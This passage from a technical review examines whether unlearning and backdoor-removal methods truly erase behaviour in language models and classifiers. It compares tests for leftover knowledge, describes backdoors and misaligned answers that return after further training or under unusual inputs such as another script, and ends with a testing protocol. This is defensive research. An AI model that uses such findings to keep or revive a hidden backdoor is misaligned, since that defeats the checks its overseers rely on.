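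Internal measurements can also miss a backdoor that remains. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely each cleaned classifier's internal activity resembled that of the backdoored one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the WaNet backdoor, the models cleaned by SAU and BI-BAU both scored 0.18. Retraining then raised attack success to 96% in the SAU model and 13% in the BI-BAU model.

### Testing the tests

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several tests on models whose contents were known in advance. GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million) learned the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem compared two kinds of model that did not give the right answers for 48 of those people. One kind had never learned the 48 facts. The other had learned them, but unlearning had then changed only its upper layers, so the facts were certain to remain in the lower ones.

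The comparison used a score (AUROC) equal to the probability that a randomly chosen fact gets a higher reading in one model than in the other. A score of 0.5 means that the test can't tell the models apart. Asking questions, including reworded ones, gave 0.51 to 0.58. Three other tests did better, with scores from 0.65 to 1.00:

- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read the city from the model's internal activity.
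- The logit lens converts the activity in each layer directly into predictions of the next word.
- The relearning test retrained the model on half of the forgotten facts and measured its accuracy on the other half, so the retraining could not supply the answers.

A backdoor with one trigger can't be split into halves like this, which makes a never-exposed control even more important.

The three tests disagreed about real unlearning methods. After NPO, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, probes found little more than in a model that had never learned the facts. Probe scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 across NPO and a second method, RMU, which scrambles internal activity. The same models relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model, with scores of 0.58 to 0.82. The lowest of these is close to 0.5, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught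 model of each size, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence of removal, because it detects only what a simple classifier can read.

Checking the probability of the correct answer takes little compute, and it flagged every unlearned model. In GPT-2, the average log-probability of the correct city was −9 in the never-taught model but between −28 and −46 in the unlearned ones. Not knowing a fact would not make the right answer so much less likely than the wrong ones, so an unusually low probability suggests active suppression. General damage explains part of the drop, since the probabilities also fell for people none of the models had learned about. The same comparison might work for a backdoor's harmful response, but the tester would need to know the trigger.

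### How long a suppressed ability lasts

Suppression can turn into removal if training continues long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a text. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

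Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two kinds of movement in the weights. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each step has a length of roughly $\eta$ (the learning rate) whatever the size of the gradient. Steps that keep pointing the same way add up to a distance of $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while steps in random directions partly cancel and cover only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

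$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the first kind of movement three times slower and the second nine times slower. The experiments fitted this: the loss of behaviour followed the first formula, and the loss of the internal representation followed the second. (Pirate training also slowed disproportionately at a lower learning rate, but drift can't have erased those backdoors, because they returned later.)

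The researchers found a similar sequence in an eight-layer model that learned English and French and then continued training on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after about step 100. If French returned to the training data before the decay, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned after the decay, the model relearned it much less well.

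Stability methods affect the slow stage. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their old values delayed or prevented the loss of the deleted rules, although the models still stopped producing them. A method meant to preserve useful skills might therefore keep a suppressed backdoor recoverable. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights towards zero, sped up the loss of the rules. Neither method is selective, and random drift would presumably also erode useful abilities that training on the new data doesn't use.

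These results come from small models whose fine-tuning data were a narrower version of the original data. In existing coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues saw the two stages only in some cases.

### When suppression is enough

A model's owner may reasonably object that a behaviour that never appears does no harm. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a standard consistent with this view, counting an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it out, even if light fine-tuning could. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly concludes that suppression protects a model from people who can only send it prompts under ordinary conditions.

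The objection is sound if the weights stay fixed and private and the tests cover the inputs the model will receive in use. Thorough removal would then add little. It also adds limited protection against someone who has the weights and can retrain them, because they could plant a new backdoor in any model. Removal matters more for dangerous knowledge, which takes a lot of resources to teach from scratch.

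Suppression is less safe when the model keeps learning, since further harmless training brought back some of the backdoors in the Llama experiments. Very long training may eventually erase what is left of a backdoor, but without the trigger the owner can't tell whether it is being erased or coming back. The same risk arises when customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights.

Unusual inputs can bring out suppressed behaviour even if the weights never change. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English. It passed the test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it when the questions were in Hindi's own script. Realigned GPT-4o models also gave slightly more misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code from their training.

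This is a greater problem for backdoors than for broad misalignment, because the attacker chooses the input and has no reason to keep to ordinary conditions. In image classifiers cleaned by the three leading methods, altering the inputs alone restored average attack success to 45–56%.

### A short protocol

A complete test needs the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour. For hidden backdoors, the test is therefore mainly useful for checking a cleaning method on models that researchers have backdoored themselves (model organisms), before an owner relies on the method for a suspect model.

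1. **Train a never-exposed control.** It should have the same design and training data as the suspect model, apart from the harmful examples, and should go through the same cleaning. Several copies with different random seeds show how much results vary by chance.
2. **Measure attack success repeatedly.** Use several hundred triggered inputs, and repeat the measurement while harmless training continues, in case the backdoor returns.
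3. **Relearn at several learning rates.** Retrain the cleaned model and the control on the same few examples, let all the weights change, and compare the fastest relearning of each. Then teach both an unrelated behaviour. If the cleaned model learns that slowly too, it may have lost plasticity in general and not the backdoor in particular.
4. **Vary the context.** Test in other languages and scripts, in the format of the original harmful data, and in tasks where the model acts as an agent as well as in chat.
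5. **Measure clean performance on more than one benchmark.** Mathematics scores can hold up while a model gets worse at following exact instructions. Methods should also be compared at similar levels of damage. Kaleem, for example, used the first checkpoint at which a model had forgotten enough, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the facts it was meant to retain, and predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before.
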